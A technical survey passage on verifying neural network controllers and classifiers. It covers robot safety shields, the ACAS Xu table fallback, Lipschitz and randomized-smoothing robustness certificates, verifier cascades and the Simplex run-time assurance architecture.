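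### A large controller and a small safety module

Models that interpret camera images and written instructions are far too large for this procedure. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) addresses this with FEARL, an architecture that splits the policy in two. A large controller, built from pretrained vision and language models, condenses the image and instruction into a short list of numbers called the context. A small safety module, with two layers of 32 neurons, takes the context and a few physically meaningful sensor readings, such as laser scanner distances, and picks the action. The offline analysis covers only the safety module.

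The safety module needs a finite input range that ε-ProVe can divide, so the controller maps every context number into the range from −1 to 1. The rules depend only on the sensor readings and must hold for every possible context. For example, the indoor robot must not drive forward when three neighbouring laser rays near the centre all read under 20 cm. Where this rule holds for every context, a controller that misreads the picture or invents an instruction can send the robot to the wrong place but can't make it drive into the wall ahead.

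The team tested four versions in simulation. Two steer the same indoor robot, one with a custom controller and the other with SmolVLA, a ready-made model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

| Task | Certified volume | Offline time | Success without shield | Success with shield | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 99.4% | 23 s | 100% | 100% | 0.09% |
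| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 min | 73.1% | 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 min | 80.1% | 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 55 min | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.74% |

Without the shield, the three robot versions had violation rates of 1.3% to 2.7%. With it, none of the four broke a rule.

The SmolVLA version had the largest drop in success rate, 11.9 percentage points, which is far more than the 2.7% violation rate that the shield removed. Indoor runs end at the goal, at a collision or after 500 steps, so the additional failures must be runs in which the robot ran out of time. The shield's substitute actions satisfy the rules but may not help the robot get around the obstacle.

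Certified volume was a poor predictor of the number of overrides. The SmolVLA version had a larger certified region than the custom one but more than nine times as many overrides, because overrides depend on where the robot goes and what it tries to do there.

### How much FEARL's certificate guarantees

FEARL's offline analysis stops after the sampling. No formal verifier confirms the boxes, so "certified" means that, with a stated confidence of 99.99%, at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. Corsi, Kim and Fox derive from this a bound on how often the robot breaks a rule:

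$$\text{violation rate} \le \rho \, d \, V$$

Here $\rho$ is the unsafe share of the certified region (0.005), $V$ is the certified volume, and $d$ is the peak density of visited states, meaning how many times more often the robot visits its most frequent states than it would if it spread its time evenly over all possible inputs. For the custom indoor version, $\rho V$ is 0.0039, so even visits ($d = 1$) would give a violation rate of at most 0.4%. Once $d$ passes about 250, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

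A robot can easily reach that density. The indoor safety module has 11 distance readings. If each were spread evenly over 60% of its range, the robot would use only 0.6<sup>11</sup>, or 0.36%, of all possible scans, so the density would be about 276. The context can only raise the peak density. In the custom version, the three context numbers that encode which of three targets the robot should reach cluster around a few points, where the density can be very high.

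Volume is also a misleading unit for rules about close obstacles, because these rules apply to very few of the possible scans. Each reading runs from 0 to 3 metres, so a rule that requires three readings under 20 cm applies to (0.2/3)<sup>3</sup>, or 0.03%, of all possible scans. A rule that requires two such readings applies to 0.44%, and all five indoor rules together apply to less than 1%. The certificate for the custom version allows up to 0.39% of the input volume to be both certified and unsafe. The safety module could therefore break the rules on about 40% of the scans to which they apply without contradicting the certificate. The rules as worded also leave a gap, because the rays are 18 degrees apart and a chair leg that only one of them hits triggers no rule.

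A second, even looser bound limits how much the shield can reduce performance. It multiplies the uncertified volume by the peak density, the maximum return (the total reward for a run) and the number of steps. With 500 steps and 21.1% of the volume uncertified, the bound is at least 105 times the maximum return. The evidence that shielding reduces performance only slightly therefore comes entirely from the experiments, and the SmolVLA result goes against it.

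A formal proof of each stored box would repair the safety bound by setting $\rho$ to zero, so the density would no longer matter. The safety module has only 64 neurons, so this may be feasible, although the context adds between 12 and 128 inputs.

The team also ran a version of the indoor policy on a physical robot, in an area of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs (61.1%) and never collided. Without it, the success rate was the same, but the robot collided in 5 of 18 runs (27.8%). If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall among the unshielded runs only about 2% of the time, so the shield very probably helped prevent collisions. How safe the robot is with the shield remains uncertain, because a robot that collides in 15% of its runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 18 without a collision.

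The physical robot's certificate was weaker too. It covered 77.1% of the volume at a stated confidence of 97.6%, and ε-ProVe tested only 100 points at a time. By Marzari and colleagues' formula, a box with 0.5% unsafe volume has a 61% chance of passing a 100-point test. Unless the extended version of ε-ProVe in FEARL uses other evidence, 100 points are too few to support 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of a box is unsafe.

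The certificate also assumes that the readings are accurate. When the laser scanner gets no valid reading in some direction, the robot's software records the maximum distance, 3 metres, so a surface that reflects nothing back looks like open space. Errors in position tracking were less harmful. They made the robot lose its way, but it kept avoiding obstacles because the rules depend only on the scanner.

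### Keeping the original table where the network differs

A shield needs written rules, which may be incomplete. The aircraft system ACAS Xu offers a better reference because its networks copy lookup tables that the aviation authorities already accept. The standard defines the system by these tables, which are computed in advance and which the aircraft consults once a second. They take up about 4 GB, and little memory of that size meets the requirements for use in aircraft, so researchers trained much smaller networks to replace them. Katz and colleagues set out to prove ten properties of those networks, but proving these properties doesn't establish that the networks give the same advice as the tables.

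*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid of the network and the original table. It uses the table's grid points as the corners of boxes, and a verifier checks for each box whether every advisory the network could give there is one that the table also gives. If the proof succeeds, the aircraft uses the network in that box. If not, it uses an extract of the original table, which the designers call the safety net. Because this fallback is the approved behaviour, nobody has to invent a safe substitute.

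The team worked with one pair of aircraft speeds, which it describes as the worst case most of the time. That left 304,000 boxes. A fast bound-propagation tool settled the easy ones in about 15 minutes, and complete solvers needed another 48 to 63 hours for the rest, mostly in the areas where the system orders a turn. Storing the boxes that failed took 974 kB for an earlier set of networks and about 4 kB for the team's own. Covering all speeds would mean 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate, the same equipment would need eight to ten months, which is practical because engineers run the analysis once and can spread it over many machines.

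Later work casts doubt on how small the safety net can be. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compares networks with the tables point by point and finds that they agree in only 57% to 70% of the states that require an avoidance manoeuvre. Much of the table for those states would then have to stay on board. Part of the discrepancy may arise because Damour and colleagues accept any of the advisories found at the corners of a box, whereas a point-by-point comparison accepts only one. The networks may also differ. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because the 2021 team did not disclose the implementation details needed to reproduce its results, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out.

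The work on decision diagrams drops the networks and compresses the tables directly, using a data structure that stores repeated parts only once. If this makes the tables small enough, there is no approximation left to verify. The hybrid does have one advantage for certification, which is that an assessor can follow its safety argument without having to trust the network. The argument is that the network agrees with the table wherever the network is used, and the system uses the table everywhere else. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, a follow-up study, arranges its evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to the evidence for it.

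### Using one proof for many inputs

ACAS Xu has few enough inputs that boxes can cover their whole range. Images have too many inputs for this, but proofs about different images still have a lot in common. Even when two input sets barely overlap, the set of values one produces at a later layer can contain the set the other produces, because the network gradually discards differences that don't matter for the class.

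*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) shortens proofs by using a template, which is a box of values at an intermediate layer. The verifier proves once that everything in the template leads to the right class. For a new input set, it computes bounds up to that layer and checks whether they fit inside the template. If they do, the proof is complete. If they don't, the verifier continues as usual. The shortcut therefore never accepts an input set without a valid proof.

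The method suits properties that break down into many similar proofs. For example, a verifier needs 729 proofs, one for each patch position, to show that no change within a 2 × 2 patch of a 28 × 28 digit image can alter the prediction. With one template per image at each of two layers, about 94% of positions on the digit images matched a template, but only about 34% did on small colour photographs. Fischer and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.2 to 2 times for patches and 1.6 to 2.9 times for combinations of rotation, contrast and brightness.

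In these tests the verifier built new templates for each image, which is of limited use to a running system. It was also tested with templates made in advance from training images and applied to unseen ones, as a deployed classifier would require. Up to 65.2% of the unseen digits matched a stored template, but the time savings were much smaller. The fastest variant reduced the time for the whole test set from 292 to 241 seconds, or 17%. Its templates were at the third and fourth of five layers, so the verifier had already done most of the computation by the time it found a match. Templates at earlier layers would save more time per match, but fewer inputs would match them.

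### When the weights change

If the operator fine-tunes the network, even slightly, the stored regions lose their guarantee until the verifier proves them again. After a small update, most of the cases that branch and bound closed for the old network will probably still close, so the verifier can reuse the old splits and only recompute the bounds. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes several such methods, called incremental verification, which use the old proof to predict which cases of the new network will need further splitting. One version also predicts how much splitting they will need.

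A verifier can also prepare for updates by proving a property for a whole family of networks. Consider again the absolute-value network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, whose weights are all 1 or −1, and the property $y \le 1.2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Suppose each weight can vary by up to 5% in size. For positive $x$, the first neuron then outputs at most 1.05 and the second still outputs 0. The output weight is also at most 1.05, so $y$ is at most $1.05^2 = 1.1025$. The same limit holds for negative $x$, so every network in the family satisfies the property, and an update that keeps each weight within 5% of its original value needs no new proof. If the weights could vary by 10%, the limit would be 1.21 and the proof would fail.

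Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, combined both ideas. They mainly tested a network with 100 neurons per hidden layer that predicts a person's movements from recent velocities and adapts to that person as it runs. They checked whether its predicted velocities and accelerations stay within reasonable limits. They set the weight margin at five times the largest change in a single update, so one proof could cover several updates. They also tested a fixed network whose permitted input range gradually shifts. In that case, the verifier reuses the earlier result if the proof covered a slightly larger range than needed, or if a precomputed Lipschitz constant shows that the shift is too small to matter.

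| What changes at each step | Time from scratch | Time with reuse | Share of the input range proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | 11.23 s | 0.95 s | 99.9% → 97.0% |
| All weights | 11.55 s | 0.43 s | 93.7% → 93.1% |
| Weights of the last layer | 11.40 s | 0.12 s | 94.4% → 93.7% |

Updates to the last layer require the least recomputation because the bounds for all earlier layers stay valid. For an image classifier with changing weights, reuse cut verification time from 75 to 8 seconds. The savings shrink as the changes get larger, and even the best case takes longer than the control period of many robots. The network can keep running on its previous, verified weights while the new ones are being verified. About 6% to 7% of the input range remained unproved after weight updates, with or without reuse, so the system would still need a fallback for those inputs.

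Verifiers can also reuse work between queries about the same network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) stores the final cases of one robustness query and starts the next from them. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) records combinations of on-off neuron settings that the verifier has ruled out. A combination that is impossible over a wide input range is also impossible over any part of it, so the verifier can skip it in a later query about a smaller range. This would help a team that first tries to prove a rule everywhere and then has to settle for proving it over smaller ranges.

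Engineers can also design a system so that most updates don't require a new proof. In FEARL, the rules must hold for every context, so a team could replace or retrain the large controller without invalidating the safety module's certified region, provided that the safety module itself stays the same. But the new controller would take the robot to different places, so the team would have to measure again how often the robot leaves the region and how much the shield affects performance.

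## Certifying a single prediction as it is made

Camera images have too many values for stored boxes to cover, but a system can compute a certificate of local robustness for each image as it arrives. The certificate guarantees that no input within a certified radius of the image gets a different prediction.

The guarantee also covers images altered before they reach the network. Suppose someone alters an image by a distance of 0.3, and the network receives only the altered version. If that version has a certified radius of 0.4, the original lies within the radius, so the network would have given it the same answer. The certificate doesn't detect tampering, but it guarantees that a change smaller than 0.4 did not affect the answer.

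Certificates of this kind can take from a few milliseconds to more than five hours to compute per input. The fastest come from networks designed for the purpose.

### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a function's output can change per unit change of its input. Let $F(x)$ be a classifier's list of class scores for input $x$, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of $F$ under Euclidean distance. If the input changes by $\delta$, the list of scores changes by at most $L\|\delta\|$.

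The prediction changes only if some rival class $j$ catches up with the winner $y$. When the list of scores moves by a distance $d$, the lead $F_y - F_j$ shrinks fastest if the winner's score falls by $d/\sqrt{2}$ and the rival's rises by the same amount. The lead therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$, which is at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|$. The winner stays ahead as long as this is less than its lead over the runner-up, so the certified radius is

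$$r = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

If $L = 1$ and the two highest scores are 2.3 and 1.7, the lead is 0.6 and the radius is 0.6/1.414, or about 0.42. The network computes the scores anyway, so the certificate requires only one more subtraction and one more division.

The hard part is finding a small enough $L$. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers always gives a valid $L$, but it can be far too large. In the absolute-value network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, each of the two weight matrices can stretch a vector by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the product is 2. The true constant is 1, because the absolute value never changes faster than its input. Using 2 instead of 1 halves the certificate, and overestimating by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ at each of ten layers would make it 32 times too small.

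Designers avoid this by choosing layers for which the product is accurate. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so its constant is exactly 1, and ReLU's is also 1. A network built from such layers has a constant of at most 1, and Brau and colleagues describe this design as by far the most common. Training then has to produce wide margins. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not help, because it would also multiply $L$ by ten.

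### When the certifier is wrong

This method depends on $L$ being a true upper bound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues could underestimate it. That certifier estimated how far each matrix can stretch a vector with a procedure that approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives too small a value. A bug made the error worse for networks with very small weights in one layer. Tobler and colleagues rescaled an ordinary digit classifier so that its behaviour stayed the same but the bug took effect. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. The team found altered images within that radius that changed the prediction for 8,682 of the images the certifier had approved.

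Because of a second bug, the certifier approved the output at any radius when all the scores were equal, even though the top score's margin over the others was zero.

Tobler and colleagues' replacement has two stages. Before deployment, it computes an upper bound on how fast the difference between each pair of scores can change, using a method that approaches the answer from above. At run time, it checks that the winner's lead over each rival is larger than the bound for that pair multiplied by the required radius. They wrote both stages in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code never approves a prediction that isn't robust. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts.

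The run-time check takes about 8 milliseconds per output, including reading and printing text but not running the network. This time does not depend on the network's size, because the check uses only the scores. A controller with a 100-millisecond period could run the check at every step.

Using proved code did not noticeably weaken the certificates. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test outputs at a radius of 0.3, while the unverified program certified 95.76%. Attacks showed that the true share of robust outputs is at most 1.72 percentage points higher. The certifier's bigger limitation is that it accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that layers usually add). On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, such a network was both correct and certified for 35.95% of images at a radius of 0.141. Tobler and colleagues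 report 78.1% as the best unverified result at that radius.

### Two billion parameters

Lipschitz networks used to be small because keeping their matrices orthogonal during training took a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates each matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it almost exactly orthogonal, and corrects the remaining error once per pass through the training data. It also replaces convolutions, the sliding filters that combine neighbouring pixels, with layers that shift some of the image's channels by one position in each direction. Hu and colleagues prove that such shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only filters applied to one channel at a time that preserve distances exactly.

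This let them train networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained separate networks for the two radii.

| Network | Radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 1 billion parameters | 0.14 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| BRONet, 86 million, extra synthetic images | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
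| LipNeXt, 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| LiResNet, 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |

LipNeXt clearly improves on earlier work at the larger radius, although it has about 40 times as many parameters as the network it is compared with. At the smaller radius, an 86-million-parameter network trained with extra synthetic images comes within half a percentage point of LipNeXt. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added only about one point at either radius. Ordinary accuracy is also 16 points lower at the larger radius, because similar classes are harder to separate when the network's output must stay stable under larger input changes.

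### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant and works with any classifier, although training the classifier on noisy images helps. For each input, the system does the following:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. Every value gets its own draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the network on the copies and count the votes. A small first batch picks the leading class, and a larger, fresh batch measures its share of the vote.
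3. Compute a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the share the class would get with unlimited samples. The error rate, often 0.001, is the highest acceptable chance that this bound is too high.
4. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, return the class. Otherwise abstain.

The certified radius is

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$.

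The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image moves the whole cloud. The leading class loses votes fastest if a flat boundary separates its region from the others and the cloud moves straight towards that boundary. If a share $p$ of the cloud is on the class's side, the boundary is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre. When the centre reaches the boundary, the class has half the votes. If the region has any other shape, the image must move at least as far before the class loses its majority.

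Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, the error rate is 0.001 and all $n$ copies vote for the same class. If the true share were $p$, a unanimous vote would have probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives $\underline{p} = 0.001^{1/n}$, which is 0.9931 for 1,000 copies. The table shows the resulting radii, along with those for a class that gets 90% of the votes.

| Samples | Radius, unanimous vote | Radius, 90% of votes |
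|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.63 |

Using a hundred times the computation increases the radius by about half when the vote is unanimous. It adds little when 10% of the copies disagree, because even unlimited samples would give a radius of only 0.64. A larger $\sigma$ gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, so a clear vote is less likely.

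The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the network's answer on the clean image. A system must therefore act on the vote to have the guarantee, which requires running the network many times. Hu and colleagues say this usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and that most evaluations therefore use at most 1,000 test images. Their ImageNet comparison includes only Lipschitz networks, so it doesn't show whether those networks certify more than majority voting does at a given radius.

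Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, compared the two directly on street scenes. Their networks label every pixel of a 1,024 × 1,024 image with a class such as road, person or car. The error rate for smoothing was 0.001 per image.

| Radius | Method | Network runs | Pixels correct and certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
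| 0.10 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | Smoothing | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
| 0.10 | Smoothing | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

Smoothing certified more pixels once it had 80 to 120 runs, but took about 600 times as long. Most of that time seems to go to the statistical tests on a million pixels, not to running the network. Going from 60 to 120 runs added only 3 seconds, or 0.05 seconds per run, which leaves about 57 seconds for the tests. Faster code for the tests might reduce the difference from 600 times to about 60.

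Smoothing certifies more pixels partly because its network needs no Lipschitz constraint and so can be more accurate. When Massena and colleagues applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network, on smaller pictures of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 runs to do better. They expect smoothing to stay ahead when there is plenty of computing time.

The Lipschitz method can also limit how many pixels' labels an attacker could change at once. Because the whole list of scores can move only so far, the squared radii of the changed pixels cannot sum to more than the square of the attacker's distance. If every pixel has a radius of 0.05, an attacker with a distance of 0.1 can change at most four labels, because 4 × 0.05² = 0.1². To find the limit, Massena and colleagues sort the pixels from least to most robust and add up their squared radii until the sum reaches the attacker's squared distance.

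A quick certificate may still be too weak to be useful. The team also tested a network that marks polyps in images from inside the bowel, which takes about 0.05 seconds per image. At a distance of 0.1, the certificate guaranteed only that the network would miss no more than 61% of polyp pixels. A surgeon would learn little from that, although the true worst case may be much better.

### How errors add up

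If each certificate may be false with a probability of up to 0.001, a system that makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, will issue up to 36 false certificates an hour on average. A false certificate does no harm unless some input within the claimed radius gets a different prediction and the system receives that input. But an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets fresh noise each time, and can keep trying until the noise produces a false certificate.

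The formula suggests that a much stricter error rate requires only a moderately smaller radius or moderately more samples. Hu and colleagues consider even rates below 0.1% unsuitable for security-critical uses and object that lowering them takes many more samples. To expect at most one false certificate in 1,000 hours at ten decisions a second, the error rate must be 1 in 36 million. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1,000 unanimous votes, this reduces the radius from 1.23 to 1.06. Keeping the radius at 1.23 would take about 2,500 unanimous votes. When votes are not unanimous, roughly three times as many samples give the same radius as before. A designer who starts from the permitted number of errors per year can therefore choose a strict error rate, provided the system can run smoothing at all.

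Certificates from Lipschitz constants and sound bounds have no error rate that accumulates over many predictions. They fail because of bugs and rounding errors, which can affect every decision in the same way.

### Bound propagation at run time

If a network has no useful Lipschitz constant, or the system using it can't tolerate a random error, the system can run a verifier on a small box around the current input. Plain interval bounds take about twice the computation of an ordinary run of the network, but they are rarely tight enough without certified training.

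Tighter bounds take much longer to compute. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) timed α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, on an older graphics card. It took about 40 seconds per image for a digit classifier with 166,000 parameters and about 120 seconds for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 417,000. A system making ten decisions a second would make 400 and 1,200 decisions in those times. Tobler and colleagues cite median times between 10 milliseconds and 7.3 seconds for other methods on small networks like theirs, so some checks of this kind fit into a control loop.

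### Trying the cheap check first

A system can reduce the average certification time by trying a quick check first and running a slower one only if the quick check fails to find a proof. This is sound as long as all the checks examine the same network, because a valid proof from any one of them is enough.

*A Cascade of Checkers for Run-Time Certification of Local Robustness* (Mangal and Pasareanu, 2022) proposes three run-time stages. The first is a quick attempt to prove robustness using loose bounds, and the second is a search for a counterexample. An exact method is then applied to inputs that the first two leave undecided, so that the system never uses its fallback on a robust input. In two case studies, the exact method was rarely needed.

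The average time depends mainly on how many inputs the quick check can settle. If it takes time $T_1$ and settles a share $s$, and the slow check takes $T_2$, the average is

$$T_1 + (1 - s)\,T_2$$

In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) ran a quick check on each image and used a slow one only when the quick check couldn't settle the result. They tested this on digit classifiers with 500 hidden neurons. The slow check uses semidefinite programming, an optimisation method that accounts for how neurons vary together, and took 329 minutes per image on its own. On one network, a quick check based on linear bounds settled 42% of the images, which reduced the average to 191 minutes. On a second network, trained to suit the quick check, it settled 82%, and the average fell to 59 minutes. Simplifying the slow check as well reduced the average to 35 minutes, 89.5% less than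 with the original slow check alone.

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues later refined the idea by treating each rival class separately. To certify a prediction of 8, the verifier must show that none of the other nine digits can score higher. The quick check may rule out seven of them, leaving only two for the slow check. The team also added a third check of intermediate strength. The table gives results for one network at a radius of 0.1, meaning that each pixel can change by at most 0.1.

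| Checks | Images certified | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds only | 12.3% | very short |
| Medium check only | 52.3% | 0.31 min |
| Semidefinite check only | 86.2% | 329 min |
| Medium, then simplified semidefinite, per image | 86.2% | 92 min |
| All three, per rival class, semidefinite simplified | 86.2% | 45 min |

An average of forty-five minutes is far too long for a running system, and an image still takes hours when the quicker checks cannot settle it for most rival classes. These cascades shorten the evaluation of a test set, where only the total time matters. A controller would have to stop after the quick stages and treat any unsettled prediction as uncertified. Even the medium check, at about 19 seconds, is too slow for a robot, though it may be acceptable for a medical scan.

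### A cascade that breaks the guarantee

Another design looks almost the same but is unsound. It puts several classifiers in a row, each with its own certifier, and returns the first certified prediction. Researchers proposed this to certify more inputs, since an input that can't be certified for one network may be certifiable for another.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that the combination can change its answer inside the radius it has certified, even if every individual certificate is correct. Consider two traffic-sign classifiers, A and B:

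- At an image $x$, A has no certificate. B says "stop" and has one, so the system answers "stop" and reports the answer as certified.
- At a slightly different image $x'$, A says "speed limit" and has a certificate. A comes first, so the system answers "speed limit".

B's certificate at $x$ is true, because B still outputs "stop" at $x'$. But the system no longer uses B at $x'$, and the certificate covers only B's output, not the choice of classifier.

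Attackers can exploit this. For some published cascades, Mangal and colleagues found altered inputs that changed the prediction for up to 88% of the test images the cascade had classified correctly and certified. One cascade had a reported certified robust accuracy of 97%, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. Almost all the cascades had lower accuracy under attack than the certified accuracy of their best single member. Mangal and colleagues also prove that a weighted vote among the classifiers can be certified soundly, although whether it helps depends on how similar the members are.

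### Abstaining

When no certificate is available, the system abstains and uses its fallback. A spam filter could quarantine the message, and a vehicle could slow down. The system may abstain often even in normal operation. On a set of clothing pictures, the Dafny certifier approved 83.65% of outputs at a radius of 0.25. At 36,000 decisions an hour, a system that abstained on the remaining 16.35% would use its fallback almost 5,900 times an hour.

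Abstaining made the remaining answers more accurate in that test. The network classified 89.1% of all images correctly, and 79.54% of images were both correct and certified. Of the certified predictions, 95% were right, compared with about 58% of the uncertified ones. Certification requires a wide margin, and networks tend to have wider margins when they are right, although a certificate doesn't establish that a prediction is correct.

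An attacker who can't change the network's prediction may still be able to make the system abstain, which triggers the fallback. A certified radius at $x$ guarantees that the prediction stays the same nearby, but not that nearby inputs can be certified too. Under the Lipschitz formula, moving the input by some distance reduces the certified radius by at most that distance. If the system requires a radius of 0.2 and the input has 0.42, no change of up to 0.22 can trigger the fallback.

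Lorenz and colleagues showed that an attacker can make this problem far worse by tampering with the training data. Adding 1% of manipulated data cut certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points when the attacker chose to activate the effect. The remaining certificates are still valid, because an attacker cannot make a sound certifier approve a false claim, but the system gets far fewer of them. A system that normally certifies 97% of 36,000 decisions an hour sends 1,080 of them to its fallback. After a drop of 95 points, it would send 35,280. If the fallback is a team of people, they cannot keep up. If it is a simpler program, the attacker has replaced the good model with a worse one for most decisions. In the researchers' tests, existing defences against manipulated training data helped little.

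Engineers therefore need to know how long the fallback can handle the full load. They should also monitor the abstention rate, because a sudden rise could mean an attack, a broken camera or merely a change in the weather.

### Certificates and test sets

Lorenz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that systems need certificates at run time, because an online certificate, unlike a test-set figure, remains valid even if the inputs in service no longer resemble the test set. Fewer inputs may then receive a certificate, but the system can detect immediately when a prediction has no guarantee, which it could not do from a stored percentage.

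Test-set figures can be unreliable even without an attacker. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracies were nearly identical (standard deviation 0.057 percentage points). At one radius, α,β-CROWN certified 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Choosing the best network on a test set does not always solve this. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the networks' results on one half of the test images correlated only weakly with their results on the other half, as low as 0.31.

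Each half in the experiment had only 50 images, so chance alone would weaken the correlation. The networks also had ordinary training, which doesn't aim for certifiable margins, so networks like LipNeXt may vary much less. Still, Le and Cao list LipNeXt's eight-point gain among eleven published improvements that came without a confidence interval.

### How far is a small distance?

All these certificates guarantee that small changes to the input won't change the prediction, where "small" refers to a distance between lists of numbers. For images, this distance is a poor measure of most things that go wrong on a road.

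A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Brightening every value by one step out of 255 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 1.52. This change is invisible, but it is outside a certified radius of 1, the larger of the two radii in the ImageNet tests. The smaller radius, 0.14, corresponds to less than a tenth of a brightness step across the whole image. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves the image by 1.73, so neither radius covers every one-pixel change of the kind that made a network classify a red traffic light as green. Rain, glare and stickers cause far larger changes.

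The radii in use are also small compared with the differences between classes. Maleki and Adibi report distances as the largest change to any single value. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, while researchers typically test with changes of about 0.03. For handwritten digits, the figures are 0.737 and 0.1. In both cases, the tested change is about a seventh of the gap. Certified radii could therefore be much larger without any conflict between these images, and the networks and methods are what limit them.

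Certificates for small distances protect against someone who makes tiny, deliberate changes to an image file or data stream. For natural changes, engineers can specify a range of rotations or brightness levels, for example, and have a verifier propagate bounds from that range. The Lipschitz and smoothing formulas above work only with distances.

Distance is a better measure when the inputs have physical units. The robot from the first section has seven laser readings. If each may be off by up to 2 cm and the other two inputs are exact, the true readings lie within 2 × √7, or about 5.3 cm, of the measured ones. A prediction with a certified radius of 5.3 cm or more is the same for every possible combination of laser errors. The engineer can get the 2 cm figure from the sensor's data sheet and calculate the required radius before deployment.

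## Checking the proposed action instead of the network

A certified radius of 5.3 cm guarantees that laser errors won't change the robot's choice of action, but that action could still drive it into a wall. To rule this out, the system can check the action itself. The network's output is already fixed when the check runs, for example at a forward speed of 0.7 m/s. The remaining uncertainty is about the world, including how far the robot will roll, whether its wheels will slip, and where a pedestrian might walk. The proof has to cover all of these possibilities, but not other outputs the network might have produced.

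Checking a speed command therefore takes the same time whether the network has 32 neurons or 32 billion. The check also works when another company built the network and won't disclose its weights. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, point out that the model behind such a check can be small, because it only has to represent what matters for safety. For a wheeled robot, that might be its position, heading and speed.

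### A controller, a monitor and a backup

Many systems that check actions follow the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of run-time assurance. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has four parts:

- An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, steers the system most of the time.
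- A monitor watches the state of the system and the proposed commands.
- A backup controller performs worse but is simple enough to verify.
- A switching rule determines when the backup takes over.

The switching rule is specific to each system. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a common approach, which is to work out the recovery region, the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. The backup takes over at the boundary of this region.

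The recovery region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow it by 4 m/s every second. It needs 15.5 m to stop, made up of 3 m before the brakes act and 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m while braking. At 14 m from the obstacle the car is still undamaged, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. If the monitor checks the distance four times a second, the car travels 2.5 m between checks, so the backup has to take over at any distance below 18 m. In general, the monitor should let a command through only if every state the system could reach before the next check is still in the recovery region.

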